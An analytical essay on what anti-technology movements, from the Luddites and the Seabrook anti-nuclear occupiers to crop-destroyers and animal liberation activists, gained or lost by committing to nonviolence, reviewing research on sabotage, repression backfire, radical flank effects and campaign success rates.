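# What Anti-Technology Movements Gained or Lost Through Strict Nonviolence

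## What a nonviolence commitment is, and the four movements compared

Organised resistance to new technology goes back at least to the English textile workers who broke machines in the 1810s. Later campaigns have tried to stop nuclear power stations, genetically modified crops and experiments on animals. The newest want to slow or pause frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. Members of these movements have disagreed, often bitterly, about which tactics are acceptable. Some campaigns required all participants to be nonviolent. Others destroyed property, and a few activists threatened or killed people. These choices may have affected what the campaigns won, how outsiders saw them and how the state responded.

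A *nonviolence commitment* is a campaign's formal rule, usually a pledge or written guideline, that participants will not use violence. *Nonviolence discipline* is how well participants follow that rule, and includes the training and enforcement that keep them to it. The Clamshell Alliance, which opposed a nuclear plant at Seabrook, New Hampshire, worked on both. According to the Alliance's *Seabrook*, everyone who occupied the site in 1977 first attended a preparation session and then joined an *affinity group*, a small group that trains, decides and acts together. At Seabrook, each group had eight to fifteen people.

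### What the rule leaves open

People committed to nonviolence may still break the law. The Seabrook occupiers were trespassing, and NH Radical History's *Clamshell Alliance* puts the number of arrests at 1,415. Gene Sharp, the American political scientist whose *The Politics of Nonviolent Action* (1973) remains the standard work on the subject, thought of nonviolent action as usually happening outside official channels. *Responses to critiques of nonviolence* (2022) therefore counts a petition as nonviolent action when it endangers its signers under a dictatorship, but treats the same petition as ordinary politics in a country with civil liberties. By that standard, a permitted march through London or Washington barely qualifies as nonviolent action, even if it is peaceful.

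A movement committed to nonviolence can still have radical aims, such as removing a dictatorship or a foreign occupier. Sharp (1973), in *Correcting Common Misconceptions*, observed that people have used nonviolent action against both, and that it can serve good causes or bad ones. Violent movements can also have modest aims. Many of the Nottinghamshire workers who smashed knitting frames wanted little more than the customary price for their stockings.

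Most protest crowds use no violence, though most have not pledged to avoid it. In *How Nonviolent Struggle Works*, a short version of his 1973 book, Sharp (2013) accepts that participants sometimes keep discipline by intuition or common accord, but recommends stronger measures, including pledges, marshals and training, where the situation is dangerous. An explicit rule against violence gives organisers grounds to turn people away before a protest and to disown those who break it. It also gives outsiders a standard by which to judge the campaign, so a single thrown bottle may do more harm to a campaign that has pledged nonviolence than to a crowd that has not.

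### Principled and strategic nonviolence

A movement may refuse violence because it believes violence is wrong (*principled nonviolence*) or because it believes violence works less well (*strategic nonviolence*). Cornell (2018) sets out the principled view in *A Catholic Worker discussion on property destruction and nonviolence*. Tom Cornell was a longtime editor of *The Catholic Worker*, the newspaper of an American pacifist movement. In his account, the activist wants to win opponents over, always leaves them an honourable way out, and treats nonviolence as a way of life.

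Sharp does not require resisters to love their opponents or try to convert them. His earlier essay, *The Technique of Nonviolent Action*, adds that the vast majority of cases have involved people who were not pacifists. In his theory of power, rulers have none of their own. They depend on officials, soldiers and workers, who can stop obeying. When resisters disobey, the authorities usually punish them. If the resisters then neither give in nor hit back, the punishment begins to look unjust to bystanders, to the authorities' own supporters and sometimes to the police who must carry it out. Sharp called this political jiu-jitsu. Later writers use the term *backfire* for repression that reduces support for the authorities because the public thinks it unjust. Violence by the resisters undermines this process because it draws attention away from their grievance and gives the authorities an excuse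 to punish them. Sharp therefore treats nonviolent discipline as part of what makes the technique work, regardless of its moral value.

Principled and strategic reasons can lead to the same pledge, but the strategic pledge is less secure because, unlike a refusal on principle, it depends on evidence that nonviolence works. A campaigner who made it for strategic reasons and came to believe that sabotage wins would have little reason left to keep it.

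### Whether breaking things counts as violence

Any campaign that writes a nonviolence pledge has to decide whether it rules out damaging property. In his 1973 book, Sharp called a two-way split into violent and nonviolent action too simple, and classed material destruction separately from violence against people. People who join the mass blockades of Ende Gelände, a German anti-coal movement, promise not to damage machines or infrastructure, according to the Sydney Review of Books. Members of the Plowshares movement also commit themselves to nonviolence, but they use hammers to damage military equipment.

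Plowshares is a largely Christian movement against nuclear weapons. *A History of the Plowshares Movement* (Laffin, 2019) dates it to September 1980, when eight people entered a General Electric plant in Pennsylvania, hammered on two nose cones for nuclear warheads and poured blood on documents. Art Laffin, who has taken part in Plowshares actions, counts 101 of them by 2019, with more than 200 participants. The activists train in nonviolence beforehand and wait at the scene to explain themselves. This is *open action*, in which people break the law without hiding who they are and accept arrest, as opposed to *covert action*, in which they hide. They argue that nuclear weapons exist to kill on a vast scale, so hammering on one protects life and injures nobody.

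The Swedish climate activist and scholar Andreas Malm rejects a secular version of this thought, that breaking a table is not violence because a table, unlike a child with a broken bone, cannot feel pain or suffer lasting trauma. His 2021 book *How to Blow Up a Pipeline* argues for adding sabotage to the climate movement's methods, but it counts property destruction as violence because it uses force to damage a thing against its owner's will. Malm argues that most people would call a crowd that wrecked every shop on the Champs-Élysées violent, and that a movement that insisted otherwise would not persuade them. He still thinks property destruction differs in kind from violence against a person, because "one cannot treat a car cruelly or make it cry". The exception is destroying what people need to subsist, such as a family's last olive grove, which he says comes close to attacking their bodies.

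Malm acknowledges that none of this justifies the destruction, which has to be justified by urgency. Malm argues that peaceful protest has not stopped investment in fossil fuels, and that selective damage would frighten investors and push states to act. Malm does not expect saboteurs to win alone, but hopes for a favourable *radical flank effect*, which is the effect, good or bad, that a movement's more extreme wing has on its moderate wing. In the Bookforum interview *The Infernos*, Malm also attacks the history that strategic pacifists rely on. They credit peaceful abolitionists with ending slavery and leave out the Haitian Revolution and the American Civil War. And after protesters burned a Minneapolis police station in 2020, the movement around them grew, and most of its later actions were nonviolent.

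Some of the most searching replies come from people close to Plowshares. Its founders included the priests Daniel and Philip Berrigan, who had burned military draft files at Catonsville, Maryland, in 1968. Dorothy Day, the founder of the Catholic Worker movement, was their friend and at first hesitated to criticise them, but according to the editor's preface to her *Dan Berrigan in Rochester*, she came to firmly oppose destroying property. Cornell argues that disarmament happens when people lay down their weapons, and that an owner who loses a weapon to activists will buy a better one. Michele Naar-Obed, a Plowshares activist, answered that the biblical prophecy of swords beaten into ploughshares does not require any particular level of effectiveness. Cornell and Naar-Obed both argue from principle but disagree, so principled nonviolence does not settle whether destroying property is acceptable.

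Jim Forest, who wrote *Nonviolent Tactics*, had himself burned draft files in Milwaukee, also in 1968. People who mean to destroy property must plan in secret, and Forest recalls that secrecy made people in his circles suspect one another, but never the real informers. An elderly cleaner found the raiders in the draft office and wanted to call the police. Two of them restrained her, and she became hysterical. Later raiders stopped waiting for arrest, and "hit and stay" became "hit and run". This is one man's memory 25 years later, but it reflects badly on his own side.

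It also supports Sharp's argument that sabotage is incompatible with nonviolent struggle, because effective saboteurs must be willing to use force on anyone who discovers them and could stop them. Sharp raises other practical objections: sabotage can accidentally injure bystanders, needs only a few people where nonviolent action needs many, and tends to provoke repression out of proportion to the damage.

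*On Andreas Malm's How to Blow Up a Pipeline* (Martin, Christoyannopoulos and colleagues, 2024) collects further responses, most of them critical. Isak Svensson argues that violence reduces participation, breaks up alliances and hardens the loyalty of officials who might have changed sides. He cites a study in which decentralised movements that took up violence succeeded in only 6.8% of conflicts. That study covered violent political protest in general, so it is weak evidence about selective damage to machines. Brian Martin addresses Malm's actual proposal more closely. He argues that repression backfires only when its targets look like victims, and saboteurs look like perpetrators. Martin also notes that Malm, who once helped deflate SUV tyres in Stockholm, never reports whether any owner switched to a smaller car.

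In the same forum, Alexei Anisin leans toward the opposite view. In Anisin's research, campaigns for regime change did best when they mixed nonviolence with unarmed violence such as rioting. But those are *maximalist campaigns*, which try to topple a government, expel an occupier or secede, and that is different from trying to stop a power station. Much of Svensson's evidence has the same limit. Anisin also objects that many campaigns researchers had coded as "primarily nonviolent" contained a good deal of violence, and this criticism applies more widely. The label describes how a campaign behaved, so a campaign can receive it without ever adopting a rule of nonviolence.

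Malm concedes to the strategic critics that most people in the global North do see property destruction as violence. The distinction between hurting a child and breaking a table may be philosophically sound, but it will not protect a campaign's reputation by itself. In 1973, Sharp placed material destruction in a separate class, which makes it possible to ask what such acts achieved without first settling whether they were violent.

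That class is wide, and the danger and fear an act causes people are a better measure of its severity than the cost of repairs. Cutting a fence is at the low end. Activists have argued for decades over whether it is violence at all, and *Responses to critiques of nonviolence* offers no right answer. The damage is slight, and most of the danger comes when guards meet the people coming through the gap. Pulling up a crop is more serious because the owner permanently loses a season's work, but it doesn't physically threaten anyone. A company's test plot is also a much less serious case than the olive grove, though a poor farmer's only field would be closer. Arson of an empty building is much worse than cutting a fence or pulling up a crop, because fire spreads, firefighters have to go in, and nobody outside can be certain that the building is empty. Threats of violence belong at the top, next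 to assault, even though they damage nothing, because they target a person and are meant to cause fear. Sharp forbids them even as a way of keeping a movement's own wavering members in line.

### Three outcomes

A *policy win* is a cancelled project, a ban, a moratorium or a binding rule that the campaign sought. Wins can be partial. At Seabrook, the owners cancelled one of two planned reactors but started up the other in 1990. *Public legitimacy* is how far people outside the movement regard its cause and its actors as acceptable. They may judge the two differently, as when a person dislikes nuclear power but dislikes the protesters even more. *State repression* includes arrests, prosecutions, surveillance, force and new criminal laws directed at a movement. It does not always hurt the campaign. Hundreds of the protesters arrested at Seabrook stayed in custody for almost two weeks out of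 solidarity, and their detention became part of the protest.

These outcomes depend on more than tactics. According to Laffin, most Plowshares trials have ended in conviction, with an average sentence of between one and two years, but juries in England, Ireland and New Zealand have acquitted people for similar acts. Political scientists use the term *political opportunity structure* for the features that make a political system open or closed to challengers, such as courts, parties and federalism. Any comparison between campaigns in different countries has to allow for these features.

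### The four movements

English machine-breakers acted in waves between 1811 and the early 1830s. The Luddites, textile workers who took their name from a mythical Ned Ludd, broke knitting frames in the Midlands, shearing frames in Yorkshire and power looms in Lancashire. In the Swing riots of 1830 and 1831, farm labourers in the south and east broke threshing machines. Both groups wanted better pay and secure work, and neither had a nonviolence commitment. They petitioned and bargained, but they also sent threatening letters and raided by night, and in 1812 Luddites shot dead a Yorkshire mill owner.

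Opponents of nuclear power organised in North America and Western Europe from the early 1970s to stop new reactors and close existing ones. They used lawsuits, elections, rallies and site occupations. NH Radical History names two early models. In 1974 Sam Lovejoy toppled a weather tower at a planned plant in Massachusetts, and in 1975 thousands of people occupied a site at Wyhl in West Germany until the authorities gave up the project. The Clamshell Alliance followed in 1976 with formal nonviolence rules, and later split over whether to cut the fence at Seabrook.

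Campaigners against genetically modified crops were most active in Britain and France from the late 1990s. They feared environmental harm and corporate control of seed, and wanted to end field trials and commercial planting. Most lobbied or put pressure on supermarkets. A minority destroyed crops. Some of these campaigners acted in daylight, ready to give their names and defend themselves in court, while others acted at night.

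The animal liberation movement wants to end the use of animals for experiments, fur and food. Its militant form began in Britain, where activists founded the Animal Liberation Front in 1976, and soon spread abroad. The movement's covert wing has released animals, wrecked equipment and set fires, and some activists have threatened company staff at their homes. The Front's guidelines nonetheless require members to take precautions against harming any animal, human or not, but they don't restrict property damage. Other activists practise open rescue, in which they enter farms, carry out sick animals and publish their own names.

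The label "anti-technology" fits the nuclear and crop campaigns fairly well, since each wanted to stop a particular technology, though many Clamshell members were keen on solar and wind power. It fits the machine-breakers badly. The knitting frame was more than two hundred years old in 1811, and the Nottinghamshire Luddites often spared frames whose owners paid the agreed rates. They objected to employers who used the machines to make shoddy goods and cut wages. The label fits animal liberation even worse, because that movement opposes a practice. Activists who want animal experiments to end object to them whatever tools are used, and may welcome a new technology that makes the animals unnecessary.

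## How nonviolence could help or cost a campaign, and how to test it

A rule against violence can affect what a campaign wins only by changing how other people act, including potential recruits, police officers, bystanders, legislators and managers of the company the campaign opposes. Kolb, in *Protest and Opportunities*, identifies five ways movements bring about political change: disrupting normal life, shifting public opinion, gaining votes and office, going to court, and drawing on pressure from abroad. Nonviolence may make it easier for a campaign to shift public opinion but harder to disrupt normal life, so its effect depends partly on which of these ways the campaign relies on.

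### What discipline may gain

The simplest gain from nonviolence is more participants. Most people can join a march, a strike or a boycott, whereas those who take up arms are mainly young, fit men, as Martin points out in *When Repression Backfires* (2026). A pledge of nonviolence probably matters most when a campaign asks people to break the law, because someone willing to risk arrest for trespass may still stay at home if other protesters might throw stones.

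Discipline may also make repression backfire. Hess and Martin (2006), in *Repression, backfire, and the theory of transformative events*, set two conditions for this. An audience must think the repression unjust, and news of it must reach enough receptive people that the authorities have to consider their anger.

The massacre at Dili, the capital of Indonesian-occupied East Timor, met both conditions. On 12 November 1991 troops opened fire on a funeral procession that was also a protest against the occupation. An independent commission later put the death toll at 271. Troops had carried out earlier massacres in East Timor, but the only witnesses were survivors with little access to the outside world. This time Western journalists were present, and one filmed the shooting. Martin lists five ways authorities try to limit outrage, and Indonesian officials tried them all. They tried to stop the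 evidence getting out and made derogatory remarks about the East Timorese. They gave a death toll of 19, then 50, and claimed that the marchers had carried weapons. They held inquiries that led to a few minimal sentences, and troops assaulted and imprisoned supporters of independence. Support abroad grew anyway, and East Timor became independent in 2002, though the fall of Indonesia's ruler, Suharto, in 1998 also contributed a lot.

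Discipline makes it harder for officials to disparage the victims or blame them. According to Martin, this is why authorities regularly accuse their opponents of violence and sometimes send in agents provocateurs to start some. But he accepts that most violence against peaceful protesters does not backfire on the attackers. *After the Massacre* (2006), which examined 31 brutal repressions, is more hopeful. It found that news usually spread well enough, and enough leaders remained, for people to organise further protests. But those are extreme events, and a campaign against a power station or a crop trial in a democracy is much more likely to meet arrests and injunctions.

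Milder repression seems to backfire less. *The outcomes of social movements* (Giugni, 1994) summarises Steven Barkan's study of civil rights campaigns in the American South. Campaigns succeeded where officials used violence, because police violence brought in the federal government, and failed where officials used the law against them. Hess and Martin suggest that legal repression backfires only when an organised movement is there to exploit it. In 1972 the authorities arrested John Richardson, an American doctor who treated cancer patients with an unproven remedy called laetrile. The right-wing John Birch Society took up his case, and the movement for alternative cancer treatments grew enormously. By 2001, when American and Mexican authorities closed some of the cancer clinics in Tijuana, that movement had shrunk and there was no significant outcry. Hess and Martin chose their cases to generate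 hypotheses, so they have not shown that this pattern is general. If it is, officials can still defeat a disciplined campaign by using the law instead of violence.

Discipline may also win over people who never see any repression. In June 1978 the Clamshell Alliance held a peaceful weekend rally at Seabrook, by agreement with the state and the utility. Katz and Hunt (1984), in *Nonviolent Protest and Third Party Public Opinion*, interviewed 144 local residents by telephone over the next two weeks. Of these, 83% thought the Alliance's recent actions mostly peaceful, and nobody thought them mostly violent. About 75% agreed that the Alliance had a legitimate grievance, although only 38% opposed the plant. Residents who thought the protest legitimate were also more likely to oppose the plant (correlation 0.42), but they may have opposed the plant first and approved of the protesters for that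 reason. Katz and Hunt had no earlier survey for comparison, so they could not tell whether the rally had changed anyone's mind.

A peaceful record should also make it harder for a government to justify new offences, longer sentences or wider surveillance. Research on the American riots of the 1960s gives this some support, but also shows that violence can bring concessions. Giugni (1998), in *Was It Worth the Effort?*, reports Welch's finding that riots led cities to spend more on controlling and punishing rioters, and much less on measures in their favour. Colby compared states and found that riots increased welfare provision. Concessions and punishment may also go to different people, since authorities sometimes repress a movement's radicals while accommodating its moderates.

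### What discipline may cost

Campaigners who renounce sabotage give up a direct way to cost their opponents money. In *The Calculus of Compromise*, Luders (2012) attributes local civil rights victories to disruption that cost businesses more than concessions would have. King (2011) argues that disruption should work especially well against corporations, because a few senior managers make the decisions.

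Disruption does not have to be destructive, though. A historian writing in the Spokesman-Recorder (2024), a Minnesota newspaper, argues that the civil rights boycotts in Montgomery and Birmingham worked because they hurt white business owners. The students who sat in at segregated lunch counters in 1960 also disrupted business by taking up the seats. Biggs and Andrews (2015), in *Protest Campaigns and Movement Success*, studied 334 Southern cities and found that sit-ins greatly increased the chance of desegregation. But households cannot refuse the electricity from one nuclear plant as easily as shoppers could avoid a segregated department store. A rule against sabotage may therefore take more leverage from an anti-nuclear campaign than it took from the students.

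Damage may also achieve less than it first appears to. Biggs and Andrews cite research by Jacobson and Royer on violence at American abortion clinics. The violence reduced abortion rates around the targeted clinic, but only for a short time, and rates rose in nearby areas as women went there instead.

Nonviolent protest can become predictable. In June 1978 the utility at Seabrook knew when the protesters would arrive and when they had agreed to leave, so it had little reason to concede anything. The sit-ins were harder to wait out. Many white leaders at first expected them to die out, but by May 1960 one store manager could see no end to them. Advance notice can also help protesters. In 1930 Gandhi spent 24 days walking to the sea to break the British salt monopoly while the country watched. The Viceroy, Lord Irwin, worried that arresting Gandhi would offend even people who disagreed with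 him, and that leaving him free would make the government look afraid.

Enforcing a nonviolence pledge can also split a movement. Organisers have to decide what breaks the pledge and whom to exclude, and members who disagree may leave. Giugni's 1998 review describes William Gamson's study of 53 American protest groups active between 1800 and 1945, which found that groups that avoided factionalism did better. Later reanalyses by other researchers largely supported that finding. But tolerating violence can drive members away too, so the harm from enforcement is only the division it causes beyond what tolerating violence would have caused.

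Whether force helps may depend on who settles the dispute. Schumaker, cited in Giugni's 1994 review, found that coercive tactics usually helped protesters when the conflict stayed between them and their target, and usually hurt them once the public became involved. Pressure that would lose a campaign a vote in parliament might still persuade a supplier to drop an unpopular customer. Button's study of the 1960s riots lists more conditions under which violence can bring change. The rioters' demands should be limited and specific, and the authorities need the resources to meet them. The violence has to be serious enough to be noticed but not so severe that it destroys public sympathy, and it has to accompany conventional, nonviolent campaigning.

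### Radical flank effects

That last condition suggests that a violent wing and a peaceful wing might achieve more together than either would alone. The American sociologist Herbert Haines was the first to study such effects systematically. His *Radical Flank Effects* treats "radical" and "moderate" as relative terms that depend on how far outsiders accept a group's aims, rhetoric and tactics as legitimate. In a positive radical flank effect, officials or donors who fear the radicals turn to the moderates, whose demands now look reasonable. In a negative one, outsiders blame the whole movement for what the radicals do, and the moderates lose support.

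Haines tested this in *Black Radicals and the Civil Rights Mainstream, 1954-1970*, mainly by tracking the funding of civil rights organisations. Morgan (1990), in *An Imperfect Assessment of Movement Flank Actions*, describes how Haines collected figures on outside income between 1952 and 1970 for seven organisations, from the cautious National Urban League to the most radical, the Student Nonviolent Coordinating Committee (SNCC). The moderates' income generally rose from 1957, and the movement's total income rose dramatically in the 1960s. After 1965 the income of the more radical groups generally fell. Haines concluded that militancy had led white donors to support the moderates. He also argued that Congress passed the main civil rights laws of 1964 and 1965 because it preferred moderate demands to radical ones.

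Morgan points out that 46% of the income figures were estimated or missing. The Black Muslims and the Black Panthers, whom Haines counted among the radicals who made moderates more acceptable, do not appear in the income data. The Panthers cannot have influenced the laws of 1964 and 1965, because they did not form until 1966. Militancy and donations may also both have risen because more Americans were paying attention to civil rights. And more money does not always advance a group's own goals. *The Price of Civil Rights* links a substantial change in the agenda of the National Association for the Advancement of Colored People (NAACP), another moderate group, to the influence of its biggest funder at the time.

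The main limit of Haines's evidence on nonviolence is that "radical" did not mean "violent". SNCC grew out of the sit-ins, and in the early 1960s it was radical because it was disruptive. Haines's figures for those years can show at most that disruptive nonviolent groups helped cautious ones. The riots and the Black Power movement of the later 1960s are more relevant to violence, and Chenoweth and Schock (2017) cite several scholars who credit them with increasing support and funding for moderates. They also describe how moderates can gain access to political elites by distancing themselves from radicals. A nonviolence pledge could make that distance visible, but only if outsiders can tell the two wings apart. Experimenters have since tested this directly.

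### Why outcomes are hard to attribute

If violent campaigns win less often than peaceful ones, violence may have hurt them, or they may have turned to it because they were already losing. Stanley (2020), in *Peaceful Protest vs. Political Violence*, studied American movements that began with lawful protest and later became violent. Such movements did not choose their tactics at random, so a researcher who simply compares success rates could blame violence for failures that came before it.

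The bias can also make violence look more effective than it is. Gamson found that groups that used violence were more successful, while groups that suffered violence were less so. But strong groups may have been able to fight when weak ones could not. Goldstone reanalysed the same data and found that national crises affected success, but tactics and organisation did not. Research on strikes is just as inconsistent. Violent strikes in Italy between 1878 and 1903 succeeded less often than peaceful ones, but a study of French strikes found the opposite.

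A government may cancel a reactor for reasons other than protest, such as falling demand for electricity, an accident that frightened voters, or an election that brought a different party to power. Suh (2012), in *Intricacies of Social Movement Outcome Research and Beyond*, gives an example of how easily researchers can be misled. The American women's movement and support in Congress for women's issues grew together, but a statistical study found that the movement had not caused the support. The growing number of women in paid work had helped both. Causes can also combine. If a campaign wins only when strong protest coincides with an accident and a sympathetic government, it makes little sense to ask what share of the win belongs to the protest.

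Kolb calls this problem causal complexity, and complains that many studies leave out public opinion. The choice of outcome can also change the result. In studies of the civil rights movement's influence on equal employment law, Burstein counted the sponsors of bills and found that protest had no effect, while Santoro measured how comprehensive the bills were and found a strong effect.

Researchers also prefer famous movements. Almost all of the comparative studies of anti-nuclear protest that Kolb reviewed drew on France, Germany, Sweden and the United States, which all had strong movements. Few looked at Belgium or Japan, where protest was weaker, or at Denmark, Ireland and Luxembourg, where opponents prevented any nuclear plants from being built. Researchers who study only strong movements cannot learn whether strength matters. Likewise, researchers who study only disciplined movements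 that won cannot learn whether discipline matters, because they miss the movements that were just as disciplined and lost.

### The strongest comparisons

When a movement splits over tactics, both factions face the same opponent, laws and economy at the same time, so those factors cannot explain why one does better. The factions may still differ in other ways, since the people who leave are often younger or angrier than those who stay. They also affect each other, and the radicals may have caused some of the moderates' gains or losses (a radical flank effect). Researchers can therefore learn more from a split about recruitment, press coverage and arrests, which they can record separately for each faction, than about a policy win that both factions wanted.

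Comparing similar movements in different countries, as Herbert Kitschelt did for nuclear power, avoids some of this interference and lets researchers see how much political institutions matter. But there are few countries to compare and they differ in many ways, so with four countries and a dozen possible explanations, several explanations will fit equally well. Kolb therefore compared 18 countries, including ones with weak or unsuccessful movements, and measured how much of each country's planned nuclear capacity was never built. Because that measure also counts reactors cancelled for purely financial reasons, Kolb added case studies that traced how lawsuits, disruption and public opinion had affected particular programmes.

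Measurements before and after an event can show whether anything changed, and they are most useful when compared with measurements from places where the event did not happen. Biggs and Andrews come closest to this. They followed individual cities over time and accounted for each city's politics, economy and existing civil rights organisations, as well as protest in neighbouring cities, which made desegregation more likely. Their study is strong evidence that nonviolent disruption can work, but because it compared sit-ins with no sit-ins, it cannot show whether violence would have done better or worse. At Seabrook, Katz and Hunt would have learned far more from a survey before the rally and another in a similar town without a rally than from a larger sample.

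## Statistical studies of whole campaigns

*Why Civil Resistance Works*, a 2008 paper by the American political scientists Stephan and Chenoweth, presents the best-known collection of violent and nonviolent campaigns. It compares 323 campaigns waged between 1900 and 2006, of which 106 were nonviolent and 217 violent. The nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and the violent ones 26%. Nearly all of the 323 campaigns had maximalist goals, such as toppling a government.

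To list nonviolent campaigns, Stephan and Chenoweth searched the literature on nonviolent conflict and social movements, then asked experts which cases they had missed or mislabelled. For violent campaigns, they relied mainly on an existing database of civil wars, which included only conflicts with at least 1,000 battle deaths. Many campaigns used both methods, so they classified campaigns as nonviolent if they were primarily nonviolent and as violent if they committed a significant amount of violence. They counted a campaign as successful if it reached its stated goal within two years of ending and had a discernible effect on the outcome.

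This procedure may make nonviolence look more successful than it was. If the police crush a nonviolent campaign in its first week, historians may never write about it, and Stephan and Chenoweth call this the major limitation of their study. But the violent list also leaves out many early failures, because a dozen guerrillas captured in their first month won't reach 1,000 battle deaths, and nobody knows which omission is larger.

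Stephan and Chenoweth offer two explanations for why nonviolent campaigns succeed more often than violent ones. Nonviolent campaigns attract more people, and repression is more likely to backfire when its victims are unarmed. Their figures support only part of this. Among campaigns that governments met with violence, nonviolent ones were more than six times as likely as violent ones to succeed fully. Mass defections from the security forces more than quadrupled a campaign's chances of success. But the researchers were surprised to find that nonviolent campaigns were not significantly more likely than violent ones to produce such defections.

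It is clearer that the number of participants matters. In later work with the same data, armed rebellions were on average one-eleventh the size of nonviolent campaigns, as a share of the population. But a movement's size could determine its method, rather than the other way around. *Learning from criticisms of civil resistance* (Onken, Shemia-Goeke and Martin, 2021) cites research by Dahl and colleagues suggesting that movements choose the method that suits their strength. A movement with mass support can rely on nonviolence, while one without it may take up arms because a small group can still fight. Popular movements would then be more peaceful and win more often, even if nonviolence did not help them win.

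### Lower success rates since 2010

*The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) extended the count to 628 campaigns through 2019. Of the 565 that had ended, 51% of the nonviolent campaigns and 26% of the violent ones had succeeded, almost the same as before. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65% in the 1990s but has been below 34% since 2010. Violent campaigns have succeeded only 8% of the time since 2010, so the relative advantage of nonviolence grew from about two to one to about four to one.

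Chenoweth puts more weight on changes in the movements than on the possibility that governments may have learned how to handle unarmed crowds. Average peak participation fell from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Organisers relied heavily on street demonstrations, which put less pressure on a government than a general strike, and on social media, which can gather a crowd quickly but builds little lasting organisation. The share of nonviolent campaigns with a violent wing rose from about a third to more than half. These changes happened in the same decade, so the trend alone cannot show which of them made campaigns less successful. The number of new nonviolent campaigns also rose, from 60 in the 2000s to 96 in the 2010s, and some of the additional ones may have been weak from the start.

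The data do not extend far beyond that point. Chenoweth's *Data Projects* lists a version that runs to 2019 and a successor that will run to 2021 but has no release date.

Nonviolent campaigns are also less likely to face mass killings. According to Peace Science Digest, which summarises academic research, 23% of nonviolent campaigns between 1955 and 2013 faced them, compared with 68% of violent ones. However, 92% of nonviolent campaigns since 2007 have met with some lethal violence.

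### Armed groups alongside nonviolent campaigns

Chenoweth's concern about violent wings draws partly on *Do Contemporaneous Armed Challenges Affect the Outcomes of Mass Nonviolent Campaigns?*, an earlier paper written with the sociologist Kurt Schock. Chenoweth and Schock found that 48 of the 106 nonviolent campaigns had an armed group operating at the same time, and that 46% of these succeeded, compared with 60% of the other 58. If armed groups made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur by chance about 14% of the time, so the result is not statistically significant. The gap was wider, 41% against 60%, when the armed group had grown out of the campaign. Every estimate of the effect that controlled for factors such as population and level of democracy was negative but not statistically significant.

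Chenoweth and Schock found that campaigns with an armed group were smaller, with about 50,000 participants compared with about 100,000 for campaigns without one in countries of similar population. Violence may have kept people away. They acknowledge that frustrated members may also have taken up arms because their campaigns had failed to draw a crowd.

An average effect near zero can also result from large effects in opposite directions that cancel out. In Chenoweth and Schock's case studies, armed groups seriously harmed the 1988 uprising in Burma and the South African campaign against apartheid in the 1950s. Armed groups both helped and hurt the movement that overthrew Ferdinand Marcos in the Philippines in 1986 and the later South African campaign. Chenoweth and Schock conclude that nonviolent campaigns often succeed despite violent flanks but "seldom because of them".

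This is fair evidence against the hope that armed groups will help a peaceful movement. It has little bearing on sabotage, because the study counted only groups that used or threatened armed force against people.

### Riots and other unarmed violence

Critics argue that the best-known figures misclassify stone-throwing, arson and window-breaking, which fall between armed rebellion and nonviolence. *Sticks, Stones, and Molotov Cocktails* (Kadivar and Ketchley, 2018) points out an inconsistency in Chenoweth and Stephan's 2011 book, which grew out of the 2008 article. The book's case studies treat stone-throwing by Palestinian youths as violence that harmed their cause, but its statistics count a campaign as violent only if it was an armed insurgency. Riots were therefore counted as nonviolent, and anything they achieved was credited to nonviolence.

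Kadivar and Ketchley tested the effect of riots separately, using machine-coded Reuters reports from 103 nondemocracies between 1990 and 2004. They found 88 cases in which a country's score on a 21-point democracy scale rose by at least three points in a month. When the number of riots in a month was one standard deviation higher, such a rise was about 8% more likely the next month. The increase in likelihood was about 13% for property damage, sabotage and graffiti, and about 19% for demonstrations. Sit-ins had no clear effect. Riots did not make a fall in the democracy score significantly more likely, but there were only 20 such falls, too few for a strong test.

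These results do not separate violence from peaceful protest very well. The catch-all category "demonstration" included some violent events, and riots tend to happen in the same months as peaceful protests. When Kadivar and Ketchley put violent and nonviolent protest into the same model, the association with violence was no longer statistically significant. Of two earlier studies that used yearly data from the *New York Times*, one found that riots had no effect on democratisation, and the other found that they made military dictatorships less likely to fall.

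The Egyptian uprising of 2011 illustrates how unarmed violence could help. Local residents burned between a quarter and a third of the country's police stations. Commanders ordered their men off the streets to protect the remaining stations, and peaceful protesters could then occupy the squares. Kadivar and Ketchley argue that the attacks made the nonviolent occupation of Tahrir Square possible. Hosni Mubarak resigned within weeks, though a military coup in 2013 ended the democratic opening.

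Kadivar and Ketchley also examined 82 transitions to democracy between 1980 and 2010. Of the 43 that involved unarmed protest movements, 30 included rioting, fights with police or property destruction. Among the 30 were Chile, Poland and Serbia, which scholars often cite as models of nonviolence. Kadivar and Ketchley do not claim that the violence caused these transitions, and their list omits every movement that rioted and lost because it includes only transitions. The list does show that a movement can involve some violence and still win.

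Anisin (2020), in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance*, went further by recoding the campaigns into four categories instead of two: nonviolent, unarmed violence, violence in reaction to state violence, and fully violent. He also added cases that Chenoweth and Stephan had left out, including some from the nineteenth century. The success rate of nonviolent campaigns fell to 48%, lower than that of campaigns with unarmed or reactive violence.

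Onken and colleagues, who are sympathetic to nonviolence, welcome the attention to mixed campaigns but dispute Anisin's coding. He classed Madagascar's 1991–1993 campaign as unarmed violence, although news agencies reported rock-throwing at only 2% of its 147 events. He also counted homemade grenades as unarmed. They note too that nineteenth-century rebels could get rifles about as good as the army's, so successful uprisings from that period are weak evidence of armed rebels' chances today.

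Their most damaging objection is that large movements are more likely to win, but also more likely to include somebody who throws a stone and to have reporters present when it happens. Unarmed violence would then be correlated with success even if it contributed nothing. The objection also applies to Kadivar and Ketchley's list of transitions. But it weakens the case for strict discipline too, since a movement large enough to win may be too large to control completely, and many such movements have won anyway.

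### Gamson's 53 American groups

*The Strategy of Social Protest* (1975), by the American sociologist William Gamson, is closer to the disputes over technology because it covers groups in a single country whose system of government survived. Gamson drew the 53 groups at random from hundreds. Abigail Fuller's review of research on how movements succeed gives their overall success rate as 49%. Groups that used violence did better on both of Gamson's measures of success, which Giugni describes as whether opponents came to accept the group as a legitimate voice for the people it represented and whether those people gained new advantages.

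Gamson called violence "more a symptom of success than a cause" in a 1989 passage that Onken and colleagues quote. On this reading, groups use violence when they are already gaining ground, and opponents attack weak groups because the risk is small.

Steedly and Foley reanalysed Gamson's data and found that a group's goals mattered more than its methods. The factor most strongly associated with success was not trying to displace the opponent. Having allies ranked second, followed by unity and by specific, limited goals. Willingness to use sanctions against opponents ranked last, though it still helped. Gamson's sample can also be used to test for a radical flank effect in ordinary American politics. Chenoweth and Schock report that the less militant groups in it were no more likely to succeed when a more militant group was pursuing the same interests.

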